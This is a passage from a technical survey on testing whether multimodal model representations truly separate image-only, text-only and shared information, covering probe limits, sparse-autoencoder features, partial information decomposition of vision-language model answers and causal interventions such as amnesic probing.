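A probe computes its guess from the code alone, so the guess can't contain more information about the factor than the code does. For a factor F with K equally common values and a probe with accuracy a, Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum in bits:

I(Z;F) ≥ log₂ K − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1),

where h(a) is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right. With five equally common types of phrasing, an accuracy of 80% means that the code holds at least 1.20 of the 2.32 bits, and 48% means at least 0.28 bits. At 20% the minimum is zero, but the code could still hold all 2.32 bits in a form that the probe can't read.

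In a simple case of the toy world, the object o and the background b are each +1 or −1, and an image code consists of the two numbers o and ob. Multiplying them gives b, so the code determines the background. But a linear probe can only add weighted coordinates and compare the total with a threshold, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. Ordinary logistic regression does worse, since its best solution is to predict 50% for everything. A network with one small hidden layer gets all four right.

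In both simulated and trained representations, a linear probe can miss information that a more complex probe finds. Alafrange and colleagues simulated some embeddings whose labels a linear probe could read and others whose labels needed a more complex probe, and they could tell the two apart by trying probes of several sizes. *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment* reports that a linear probe predicted an object's size less accurately than a nonlinear one, even though the captions mentioned size correctly. Vo and colleagues used only linear probes, so all their leakage figures, including the low ones for their own method, are lower bounds.

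Larger probes overfit more easily when data is limited, which lowers their test accuracy. It is therefore better to report accuracy for several probe sizes than for one. If accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the code probably holds more information than the probes recovered.

Larger codes generally leaked more in Vo and colleagues' tests. But in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment*, where the captions mentioned only colour, increasing the code from one coordinate to between two and four made colour almost perfectly readable and added little information about the omitted factors. The factors there were independent of each other, which may be why the extra coordinates leaked so little. Because the effect of code size varies, a result at one size isn't enough to judge the method in general.

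### Uncorrelated codes can share information

Several methods penalise correlation or similarity between codes, and it is tempting to use the same measure as proof that they are separate. Suppose that A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and that B = A². Their correlation is zero, because the average of A is 0 and so is the average of AB:

( (−1)(1) + (0)(0) + (1)(1) ) / 3 = 0.

Yet A determines B completely. B is 1 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, so its uncertainty is

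−⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ = 0.918 bits,

and A and B share all of it.

If A were a coordinate of the image-only code and B a coordinate of the shared code, the orthogonality loss in DisentangledSSL would be zero. A linear probe would also miss the overlap, because its best accuracy in predicting B from A is two-thirds, the same as always predicting 1. A probe that can compute the absolute value of A would predict B perfectly.

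Two codes can also be orthogonal for every input and still contain the same information. If o represents the object in a picture, a shared code (o, 0) and an image-only code (0, o) always have a dot product of zero, although both contain only the object. Zero correlation guarantees independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, but these methods don't ensure that their codes are.

### Estimating the overlap in bits

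A mutual-information estimate can in principle detect any dependence, including B = A², but in practice it can be too low for several reasons. One is that InfoNCE cannot exceed log₂ N bits when it compares N items. McAllester proved that any high-confidence lower bound has a similar limit. As *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) explains, the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the information, so certifying 20 bits would take about a million samples.

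McAllester suggests estimating two entropies instead, each from the error of a trained predictor, and subtracting one from the other. This gave more realistic values than lower bounds did. But each entropy estimate is an upper bound, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

The ceiling is a problem mainly for large amounts of information, such as everything that an image and its code share. Leakage usually involves a few bits, which the estimator may miss. Suppose InfoNCE uses the similarity score wAB and training can adjust only the weight w. For the A and B above, the best weight is zero, so the estimate is exactly 0 bits even though A and B share 0.918 bits. A score that can compare A² with B would bring the estimate close to the true value as N grows.

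A small estimated overlap is thus weak evidence of separation. It is even weaker if training minimised the same estimate, since the encoder may have learned to represent the overlap in a form that the estimator can't detect. An evaluation should use a different estimator and first test it on a known overlap, for example by adding a copy of a shared factor to the image-only code and checking that the estimate rises by about the right number of bits.

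### Which features fire for images and which for text

Probes can test only for factors that someone has listed, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list. It is a small network that learns a large set of directions and is trained to reconstruct each embedding accurately as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as "red" or "two women".

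Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on COCO embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each feature a modality score, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its average activations on images and on captions. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, and 0 means that only captions do. In all four models, most features scored near 0 or 1, and these features accounted for almost all of the total activation.

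This doesn't mean that CLIP's embeddings contain mostly unshared information. The score depends on which kind of input activates a feature, but information is shared if either kind could supply it. One feature for dogs in pictures and another for dogs in captions would score 1 and 0, even though both would carry the object bit.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each feature's direction alone to sort embeddings into images and captions. The most active features were often close to 100% accurate, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than 50%, which means their directions are nearly orthogonal to the directions that separate the modalities. A feature can therefore respond almost only to images even though its direction barely distinguishes images from text.

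Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the thresholding that keeps most features inactive. Suppose that the captions' scores along one direction follow a standard normal distribution and that the images' scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 0.5. The best cut-off separates images from captions with only 60% accuracy. But if the feature is active only above a score of 3, it responds to 0.62% of images and 0.13% of captions, a ratio of nearly five to one. In a real autoencoder, only a limited number of features can be active at once, which can make the split sharper.

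*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) applied a different autoencoder to the same four models, and far more of the resulting features responded to both images and captions. This autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which selects features one at a time. It picks the feature that best fits the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

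The toy vectors with a modality gap show why this could happen. A dog picture is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a dog caption is (0.6, 0, −0.8). An ordinary autoencoder can reproduce each vector with a single separate feature, which is as sparse as possible. If matching pursuit has learned features for "image", "caption" and "dog", it first subtracts the large third coordinate. That leaves (0.6, 0, 0) in both cases, so it selects the same dog feature for both. Costa and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis. They also warn that the method makes greedy choices and assumes a hierarchical structure that embeddings may not have. The proportion of features that look shared therefore depends partly on the method used to extract them.

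### Whether a shared feature means the same thing

A feature that responds to both images and text may respond to unrelated things in each. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) checked this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that generates text answers. For each feature, one model described the image regions that activated the feature most strongly. A second model summarised these descriptions and the activating text separately, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. One feature responded to pug faces in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

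Liao and colleagues also trained a modified autoencoder, S²AE, which groups neighbouring, related image patches into regions and encourages each feature to respond to one region as a whole. The table gives the ordinary autoencoder's result, then S²AE's. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Layer | Features with both an image and a text meaning, % | Of these, consistent, % | Consistent, as a share of all features with a clear meaning, % |
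|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2 / 72.1 | 29.4 / 33.7 | 22.7 / 24.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 / 48.2 | 32.7 / 36.6 | 25.2 / 17.6 |
| 15 | 68.1 / 40.4 | 32.2 / 34.8 | 21.9 / 14.1 |
| 20 | 65.6 / 54.9 | 30.8 / 31.9 | 20.2 / 17.5 |

In the ordinary autoencoder, about two-thirds of the features that seemed multimodal had visual and textual meanings that didn't match. Liao and colleagues present S²AE's higher consistency as better alignment between the modalities. But S²AE also produced fewer features with both meanings, and at three of the four layers the consistent ones were a smaller share of all features. Consistency rose at those layers because there were fewer inconsistent features.

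The number of features that count as multimodal also depends on how similar their visual and textual meanings have to be. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) described features of LLaVA-NeXT in words, once from images and once from text, and called a feature multimodal if the two descriptions were similar enough. Of 249 features, 223 passed at a similarity threshold of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and 23 at 0.9. They chose 0.8 as a compromise, but no property of the model makes that threshold the correct one.

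### One concept, two directions

The search for shared features has so far assumed that a concept has one direction in the common space. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Same Concept, Different Directions* by training one autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and another on its caption embeddings. For each of 65 COCO categories, they picked the feature in each autoencoder that best detected the category. The average cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

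Two autoencoders can also differ by chance, so Lee and colleagues trained a second pair with different random seeds. The average distance between features that tended to fire together was 0.560 between the image and text autoencoders, but only 0.168 between two image autoencoders and 0.170 between two text autoencoders. Training noise therefore doesn't explain most of the difference between the image and text features.

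The distance is much smaller for the features that different runs reproduce best, at about 0.27 for pairs in which both features ranked in the top 5% for stability. Unreliable features may inflate the overall average. Alternatively, contrastive training may align common concepts more closely, and autoencoders may also recover those concepts more reliably. Lee and colleagues also suggest that training aligns common concepts more closely, using a calculation in which frequent features contribute more to the similarity of matching pairs.

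An image feature and a text feature can be far apart and still represent the same thing, so a low cosine similarity between them doesn't show that their content is modality-specific.

### Signs of false separation

Leakage is the most familiar sign that codes are not separate, but some of it may be unavoidable in real data. Vo and colleagues tested private codes on VGGSounder, a set of video clips in which annotators marked what viewers could hear, see or both. One clip had the sound-only label "wind noise" and the picture-only label "wind rustling leaves", although moving leaves are also a clue to the sound. Across all methods, private codes that did better on their own labels also revealed more about the shared labels. Leakage scores are therefore comparable only between codes that hold about the same amount of their intended content.

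A concept can also appear twice, once in each modality's code, and look like two unshared concepts. Lee and colleagues found this with their two autoencoders. When they compared the image and text codes coordinate by coordinate, the right COCO caption came first in 0.0% of searches. They then renumbered the text features so that image and text features that fired together had the same position, and recall rose to 16.0%. Renumbering adds no information to the codes, so the shared content was already there. The renumbering paired the right features for only 29 of the 65 categories, compared with 16 for a single autoencoder trained on both modalities.

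Forcing duplicates together can cause the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues analysed a simplified case with one concept, whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity of ρ. With a weak alignment penalty, the autoencoder keeps two features. Above a certain penalty weight, it replaces them with one feature halfway between, which loses a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared size, or about a quarter at the similarity they measured in CLIP. At a high enough weight, one of the two penalties they studied can also switch the feature off for both modalities.

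Whole codes can collapse in a similar way. *MultiLoReFT* warns that training often settles on a solution where the modality-specific codes hold everything and the shared code learns nothing useful. A test that only checks the shared code for unshared content would give this failure a perfect score, but probing the modality-specific codes for shared factors reveals it.

Finally, retraining the autoencoder may change the division. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with different seeds on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and matched their features as well as possible. The average similarity was only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 across the 512 most active, which made up about 99% of the total activation. Many of the unstable features represented rare but sensible concepts, such as yaks. Claims about common features are therefore much safer than claims about rare ones.

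Retraining with a new seed can rotate or rescale a learned code without changing what it contains, so comparing coordinates between runs can suggest a change in content when there is none. Probe accuracies should stay about the same across runs. If a factor moves from the shared code to the image-only code when only the seed changes, the data and the objective did not determine which code it belonged in.

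## Measuring how far an answer depends on image, text or both

Even if an image-only code holds only the background, a model may never use the background in its answers. Partial information decomposition (PID) therefore measures information about the answer, and splits the total that image and text together provide into four parts. Williams and Beer proposed the method in 2010, and in 2026 several groups applied it to vision-language models that write answers.

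### Four terms and three equations

Let X be the image, T the text and A the answer. Redundancy, R, is information about the answer that either input provides alone. The image-unique part, U_X, comes only from the image, and the text-unique part, U_T, only from the text. Synergy, S, appears only when the two are combined. None of the four can be negative, and three equations tie them to ordinary mutual information:

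I(X,T;A) = R + U_X + U_T + S

I(X;A) = R + U_X

I(T;A) = R + U_T

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives

R − S = I(X;A) + I(T;A) − I(X,T;A).

Ordinary mutual information therefore determines the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either. It also determines U_X + S, which equals I(X;A|T), the information that the image adds once the text is known.

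### A bit that belongs to neither input

Suppose every picture shows a dog or a cat, the question is "Is this a dog?" or "Is this a cat?", and all four combinations are equally common. Let the image bit be 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and let the text bit encode the animal named in the question the same way. If "yes" is 0 and "no" is 1, the answer is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 exactly when they differ.

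Given only a picture of a dog, "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers, and the same is true given only the question. So I(X;A) and I(T;A) are both 0 bits, while image and text together give 1 bit. Since no term can be negative, R, U_X and U_T must all be zero, and S is 1 bit.

A split into visual and textual factors cannot assign this bit to either side. Even if one code holds only the animal in the picture and another holds only the animal in the question, neither code alone will predict the answer. A bottleneck that kept only what the picture and question share would do even worse. The two bits are independent, so the shared code would be empty and accuracy would fall to 50%.

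### Sharing with each other and agreeing about the answer

Redundancy differs from the shared information I(X;T), which is defined without reference to an answer. In the toy world of captioned dogs and cats on beaches and in forests, the image and caption share the object bit. But if the answer is the background, redundancy is zero because the caption gives no information about it.

Conversely, the image and text can give redundant information about the answer even when they share no information with each other. Suppose the image bit and the text bit are independent, and the answer is 1 only when both are 1. Under a common definition, the redundancy is 0.31 bits. A 0 in either input rules out the answer 1, so each input alone gives some of the same information about the answer. High redundancy therefore doesn't prove that a shared code has anything to hold. Even when a shared code holds a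 lot of information, the answer may not use it.

### Two definitions of redundancy

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so redundancy needs its own definition. In their 2014 definition, Bertschinger and colleagues keep the image's relation to the answer and the text's relation to the answer fixed, but let the pairing of images with texts vary. The smallest joint information across all such pairings is R + U_X + U_T, and any additional information from the real pairing is synergy. In the dog-or-cat example, the picture, question and answer can all be made independent without changing either relation, so the minimum is 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

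Williams and Beer instead took, for each possible answer, the amount of information from the less informative input, and averaged these amounts. The two definitions disagree, for example, when the answer has to report both the background of a picture and the phrasing of its caption, which are independent bits. Each input gives 1 bit about the answer, and together they give 2. The 2014 definition yields 1 image-unique bit and 1 text-unique bit. The Williams–Beer rule yields 1 bit of redundancy and 1 of synergy, because it treats equal amounts of information as the same information. Both results satisfy all three equations. Wen and colleagues point out that the terms depend on the chosen measure, so a figure for synergy is hard to interpret without its definition.

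### Checking an estimator on known cases

There are too many possible pairings of photographs and sentences to search them all. To handle this, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) introduced BATCH, an estimator based on the 2014 definition, in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*. Two small networks assign a weight to each combination of image, text and answer in a batch. Rescaling makes the weights satisfy the two fixed relations, and training adjusts the networks to minimize the joint information.

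BATCH recovered the exact values on simple logical functions of two bits, including exclusive-or. It did much worse on high-dimensional inputs that Liang and colleagues generated from hidden 50-dimensional vectors. The true values below are approximate because they come from the accuracy of the best model on each dataset.

| The answer depends on | True value, bits | BATCH estimate of that term | Largest false term |
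|---|---|---|---|
| Content common to both inputs | 0.58 redundancy | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Content of the first input only | 0.56 unique | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both inputs in combination | 0.56 synergy | 0.15 | 0.11 redundancy |

BATCH recovered about half of the redundant and unique information but only about a quarter of the synergy, and it counted some of the synergy as redundancy. The correct term still had the highest estimate each time, so comparisons between the terms are more reliable than their values in bits.

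Liang and colleagues also used a related estimator on clustered features to decompose the correct answers in two sets of questions about pictures, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR. Synergy made up 75% of the total for VQA 2.0 and 83% for CLEVR. Human annotators attributed both entirely to synergy, as one would expect for questions like "Is this a dog?".

### Twenty-six models and their multiple-choice answers

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, March 2026) applies BATCH to 26 open models with between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters. It decomposes each model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The model chooses from a short list of options, and the two sources are the average of its image embeddings and the average of its text embeddings. To find out what the text alone predicts, Xiu and colleagues replaced the image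 embeddings with random noise of typical mean and spread. They replaced the text embeddings in the same way to find out what the image alone predicts.

Redundancy and image-unique information were mostly small, so the models differed mainly in synergy and text-unique information. The InternVL and Qwen families had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. The table shows the rank correlations between synergy and two other measures across the models.

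| Benchmark | Content | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | 0.36 | 0.46 |

In June, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, repeated the analysis on 20 models and six benchmarks. Their values on MMBench show how far models can differ:

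| Model | Synergy, bits | Text-unique, bits | Accuracy lost without the image, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 1.47 | 0.29 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.10 | 0.63 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.17 | 1.70 | 1.3 |

The March study had found 1.11 bits of synergy for the same Qwen model and 0.17 bits for the same Gemma model. This close agreement shows that the calculation is repeatable, but it does not independently confirm the results. Both groups used BATCH and the same kind of noise, so any bias in the procedure would affect both sets of results.

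The main experiments in the June study use video and sound and hold the question fixed. On questions about music videos that were meant to require both, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits of video-unique information, 0.65 bits of audio-unique information and only 0.32 bits of synergy. So models that combine a picture with a question may not combine two sources of evidence as well.

### What the answer format and the noise contribute

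Part of the pattern arises because the models are asked to answer with a letter. The image doesn't show which letter labels which option, so I(X;A) should be close to zero however well the model processes the image. R and U_X can't exceed I(X;A), so they should be close to zero too. Fang and colleagues did find less than 0.03 bits of image-unique information for every model and benchmark. The models may still have used details that only the image contained. If the answer had been "dog" instead of "B", and the question had been the same every time, the same visual evidence would have counted as image-unique.

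When the format makes R and U_X zero, synergy equals I(X;A|T), the information the image adds to the text, under every definition of redundancy. Removing the image measures nearly the same quantity, so it is unsurprising that the two measures are strongly correlated.

The noise is a more serious problem. The text's information about the answer should be measured by averaging over the real pictures that could accompany it, but a model given noise may just guess. Suppose a model correctly answers "Is this a dog?" and "Is this a cat?" for real pictures, but with noise always answers "yes" to the dog question and "no" to the cat question. The procedure would then record 1 bit of text-unique information and no synergy, when the reverse is true.

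In one of Xiu and colleagues' examples, Gemma 3 correctly identified Massachusetts on a map, although it preferred Vermont without the image. The decomposition gave high text-unique information and no synergy, which they interpret as visual evidence overriding a language prior. But a preference for Vermont is hard to count as information about the answer "Massachusetts". They acknowledge that their terms describe the model under this masking, not under natural inputs of only an image or only text.

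The problem is clearest on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions. Fang and colleagues report between 0.18 and 0.42 bits of redundancy there. Xiu and colleagues, who also found redundancy on POPE, suggest that seeing an object and understanding its name can each confirm that it is present. This can't be right for a balanced set of questions because, as in the dog-or-cat example, the answer depends on both what the question asks and what is in the picture. A yes-or-no answer can also hold at most 1 bit, but the four terms in the June study add up to more than that for 16 of the 20 models, so at least some of the terms must be too large. The highest total is 1.38 bits, for Gemma 3 12B.

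Even so, the estimates may contain information that simpler measures miss. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with more weight on examples where the decomposition suggested unused synergy and less on those where the text dominated. Accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, was 64.3%, compared with 62.0% with equal weights and 63.0% with weights based only on how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty. For Gemma 3 12B, however, the same procedure gave lower accuracy than equal weights, 54.3% compared with 56.2%.

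### From image tokens to question tokens

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (February 2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *How Vision Becomes Language*. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of question about photographs from GQA, with at least 900 examples of each kind. At every layer, they averaged the vectors at image positions, separately averaged those at question positions, and used the two averages as the sources. Their estimator, PID Flow, reduces the number of dimensions, transforms the result to look Gaussian and then applies a formula for Gaussian variables.

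Image-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined, while text-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 82% of the information was text-unique and 6% image-unique. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language instead of fusing the two. Xiu and colleagues, however, found that synergy rose and text-unique information fell in the last layer of the same model.

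Much of this conflict comes from the choice of sources. In the dog-or-cat example, the picture and the question as the model receives them have 1 bit of synergy. Suppose that attention then copies the image bit to a question token. The vectors at question positions now determine the answer by themselves, so the same bit counts as text-unique, although the model's answers haven't changed. "Text-unique" in the February study therefore means information that is available at question positions and not at image positions, whichever input it came from. Liang and colleagues had already shown that the terms are sensitive to such mixing. When they described the same points in polar instead of Cartesian coordinates, the total information stayed the same but its division changed completely. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues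 (2026) also decomposed internal embeddings, in six models, and found low synergy too.

The February figures also have problems. Synergy is below 2% according to the abstract, a figure that Wen and colleagues repeat, but in the results table it averages 1.28 of 22.28 bits in the last layer, or 5.7%, and exceeds 2% for every kind of question. The total is also implausible. An answer that carried 22.28 bits would need about five million equally likely values. If the target is instead a continuous score for the correct answer, as an appendix says, the Gaussian formula implies that the vectors predict this score with less than a ten-trillionth of its variance unexplained. Under the stated rule, redundancy is the smaller of I(X;A) and I(T;A), so one of the unique terms must be zero, yet both are positive for five of the six kinds of question. Wu and colleagues call their terms "operational proxies"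 and advise caution about absolute values.

To test their account, they stopped question tokens from attending to image tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They expected image-unique information, synergy and the total to rise, and all three did for questions about spatial relations and about logical combinations of objects. But text-unique information also rose for these questions, by 7.7% and 3.8% respectively, and it didn't fall by more than 3.3% for any kind of question. It should have fallen steeply if most of it had been visual content that reached the question tokens through the blocked attention. The test therefore gives little support for the idea that the text-unique term measures translated visual evidence.

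None of the three studies tested its whole procedure on a model whose decomposition was known. Xiu et al. and Fang et al. relied on Liang et al.'s checks of BATCH. Those checks involved neither noise masking nor a language model. A model trained on the dog-or-cat questions would be a simple test, since a sound procedure should measure 1 bit of synergy and nothing else.

Even exact values would not show how a model arrives at its answers, because a decomposition of inputs and answers depends only on which answers go with which inputs. Two models that give the same answers have identical decompositions, even if one copies the image bit to a question token in layer 5 and the other compares the two bits at the last position in layer 30.

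### Predictions for a bottleneck's codes

The same equations apply when learned codes take the place of the inputs. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) makes this substitution for representations that keep all the information their inputs give about the answer. For codes that meet this condition, a decomposition of the inputs predicts which codes a probe will need. In the captioned toy world, with perfectly separate codes, the predictions are:

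| Answer | Decomposition for image and caption | Codes that predict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 bit redundant | Shared |
| Background | 1 bit image-unique | Image-only |
| Phrasing | 1 bit text-unique | Text-only |
| Whether the background and phrasing bits differ | 1 bit synergistic | Image-only and text-only together |
| Whether the object and background bits differ | 1 bit image-unique | Shared and image-only together |

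The last row shows why matching terms to codes by name can mislead. The answer is whether the object and background bits differ, which the image alone determines, so the information is image-unique. But one code holds the object bit and the other holds the background bit. Neither code predicts the answer without the other, so the information is synergistic between the two codes.

The decomposition also predicts the effect of removing content. Without the image, a model loses U_X + S bits about the answer, so the image can still matter when its unique term, U_X, is low. Liang and colleagues confirmed this on smaller multimodal models. Where a modality's unique information was at most 0.05 bits, the drop in performance without that modality still correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01). A bottleneck that keeps only what image and text share should therefore reduce performance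 only slightly on tasks where redundancy dominates, but substantially on tasks where synergy dominates. If accuracy on a high-synergy task does not fall with such a bottleneck, either the shared code contains information that image and text do not share, or the synergy estimate was wrong.

Wen and colleagues classify DisentangledSSL as targeting redundant and unique information but not synergy. Its shared and modality-specific codes can still contain both pieces of information that a synergistic answer combines. Testing this requires a nonlinear probe on the codes jointly, since a linear probe would miss an exclusive-or.

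## Changing a factor inside the model to see whether the answer changes

A probe can show that a code contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the code inside the model, which they call an intervention, and see which answers change.

### Present but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that the final vectors of BERT, an older language model that predicts words, contained information about phrase boundaries that word prediction didn't depend on. A linear probe on these vectors could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. The researchers then deleted the directions that the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than that baseline. BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely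 changed, going from 94.0% to 94.2%.

Other properties did affect BERT's accuracy. Deleting information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it to 83.1%. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the drop in accuracy after deletion, though six is a small sample.

Whether a model uses a property also depends on the task. In this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Similarly, a code that doesn't affect captions might still affect answers to questions about details.

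The method deletes only what linear probes can find, so information that only a nonlinear probe can read may survive it.

### Removing, swapping and amplifying a code

Suppose that the model's internal state in the toy world is (o, b). The shared code o is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the image-only code b is +1 for a beach and −1 for a forest. A dog on a beach is then (+1, +1), and there are three common ways to change its image-only code:

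| Change | New state | Does any picture produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the code | (+1, 0) | No |
| Swap it for that of a forest picture | (+1, −1) | Yes, a dog in a forest |
| Multiply it by 5 | (+1, +5) | No |

Researchers usually remove the code by replacing it with zeros or with its average over many pictures. Here both replacements equal 0, a value that neither a beach nor a forest produces. If the model then answers wrongly, the cause may be the missing background or the unfamiliar value.

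A swap allows a more specific prediction. The answer to "Where was this taken?" should change from "beach" to "forest", while the answer to "Which animal is this?" should stay "dog". General damage could lower accuracy, but it would rarely produce exactly this pattern.

Amplifying the code should push the model towards the answers that the code supports, but the model may reach them through a pathway it never normally uses. Suppose that a later neuron responds only when b exceeds 3, and that it makes the model output "beach". No real picture activates this neuron, but the amplified code does, so the model gives the expected answer. Optimised heat maps can cause similar pathway rerouting.

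Swaps can also produce unnatural states, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. In their example, natural states fill a disc. If its radius is 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough swaps will always produce such states unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the coordinates. For two codes, filling such a box means that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Photographs don't meet this condition, since polar bears, for example, hardly ever appear in deserts. Swaps are therefore safest between pictures whose contents could plausibly be combined.

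Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention shift a trained model's states away from natural ones. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. This can happen even when the output changes as predicted. Measuring how far the altered states lie from natural ones at least shows how serious the risk is.

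### A worked test with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model receives each photograph only as a shared code and an image-only code, together with a question that has four possible answers. One hundred questions concern content that the photograph's caption states, and another hundred concern content that only the image shows. The captions serve to sort the questions and don't appear in the prompt. The test has five steps:

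1. Check that the unaltered model does about equally well on both groups.
2. Replace the image-only code with its average over other pictures, and ask all 200 questions again.
3. Restore the code and remove random directions instead. They should match the code both in number and in how far their removal moves the model's state.
4. Remove the shared code in the same way.
5. Swap image-only codes between pictures, and check whether the answers follow the codes.

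If the labels are right, the first three steps might give these accuracies:

| Change | Content the caption states | Content only the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Image-only code removed | 88% | 40% |
| Random directions removed | 85% | 85% |

Removing the image-only code lowers accuracy by 50 points in one group and 2 in the other. The random removal lowers it by 5 points in both, so general damage can't explain the large drop. With 100 questions per group, the standard error of an accuracy near 90% is about 3 points, so 88% and 85% are not reliably different.

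Guessing would give 25%, so a score of 40% could mean that some image-only content has leaked into the shared code, or that the model is using general knowledge, such as that grass is usually green. Asking the same questions without any picture would show how many it can answer from general knowledge.

Other results would count against the labels:

| Accuracy without the image-only code (caption-stated / image-only content) | Interpretation |
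|---|---|
| 45% / 40% | The code also holds content that captions state, or removing it damages the model in general |
| 40% / 88% | The code holds what captions state, so its label is wrong |
| 88% / 40%, with the same result for random directions | Questions about image-only content are easier to disrupt, and the test says nothing about the code |
| 89% / 89% | The answers don't depend on the code |

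An accuracy of 89% in both groups would refute the claim that the model needs the code for its answers. It would not establish what the code contains, because a probe might still read the background from it.

Removing the shared code should reverse the pattern, but the wording of the questions can affect the result. "What is behind the dog?" requires the model to find the dog first, so removing the shared code could make the answer wrong even if that code held no information about the background.

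### When the random control overturns the result

The random control can completely change the conclusion. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments. Using the original deletion method to remove each word's grammatical role lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it even further, to 4.7%. The method called for 779 deletions from vectors of only 768 numbers, so very little information of any kind could survive.

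More precise methods showed that BERT used grammatical roles, which the original deletion method could not have shown in this replication. Mean projection removes one direction per class, found from the difference between that class's average vector and the average of the rest. Removing 41 such directions lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear probe could use, lowered accuracy to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for its random control.

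A second control is to restore the deleted information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the true grammatical labels and retrained the output step. Accuracy reached 96.8% after mean projection but only 87.1% after the original method, which must have destroyed other information too. For the photographs, one could state the missing content in the prompt, for instance "The background is a forest". If accuracy on those questions stayed low, removing the code probably damaged more than the model's access to the background.

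### Copies elsewhere in the model

A model may need some content and still give the same answer when that content is removed from one code. For example, if two attention heads each copy information about the object from the image to the text, the answer stays the same when either head is removed, so a researcher has to remove both to see that the model relies on them.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found this kind of redundancy in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked ten models to name the main object in COCO photographs and kept 200 examples with correct answers. They stopped one head at a time from passing image information to the text, replacing its image input with an average instead of zero to avoid unnatural states. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect.

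They therefore blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear model to predict the right answer's score from which heads were intact. For every vision-language model, the linear model explained more than 77% of the variance on average. They then ranked the heads by their fitted weights. A fairly small group was enough to recover 80% of the score, but bringing the score below 20% required blocking a much larger group. This difference grew with model size, so larger models seem to have more spare routes.

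For a learned code, this means testing the model both without the code and with only the code. If the code is enough by itself but the model also works without it, the same content probably exists elsewhere in the model.

The heads that attended most to the image were not reliably the most important, so attention weights can't replace the intervention. It also matters which tokens the intervention changes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting image information reach only a few tokens after the question preserved 97.7% of the score obtained with the selected heads. Earlier blocking experiments on LLaVA found that the question tokens carried much of the visual information. Kim, Kang and colleagues always asked for the main object without naming one, which may explain the difference. A change at the question tokens could therefore have a large effect on the answers to some questions and none on others.

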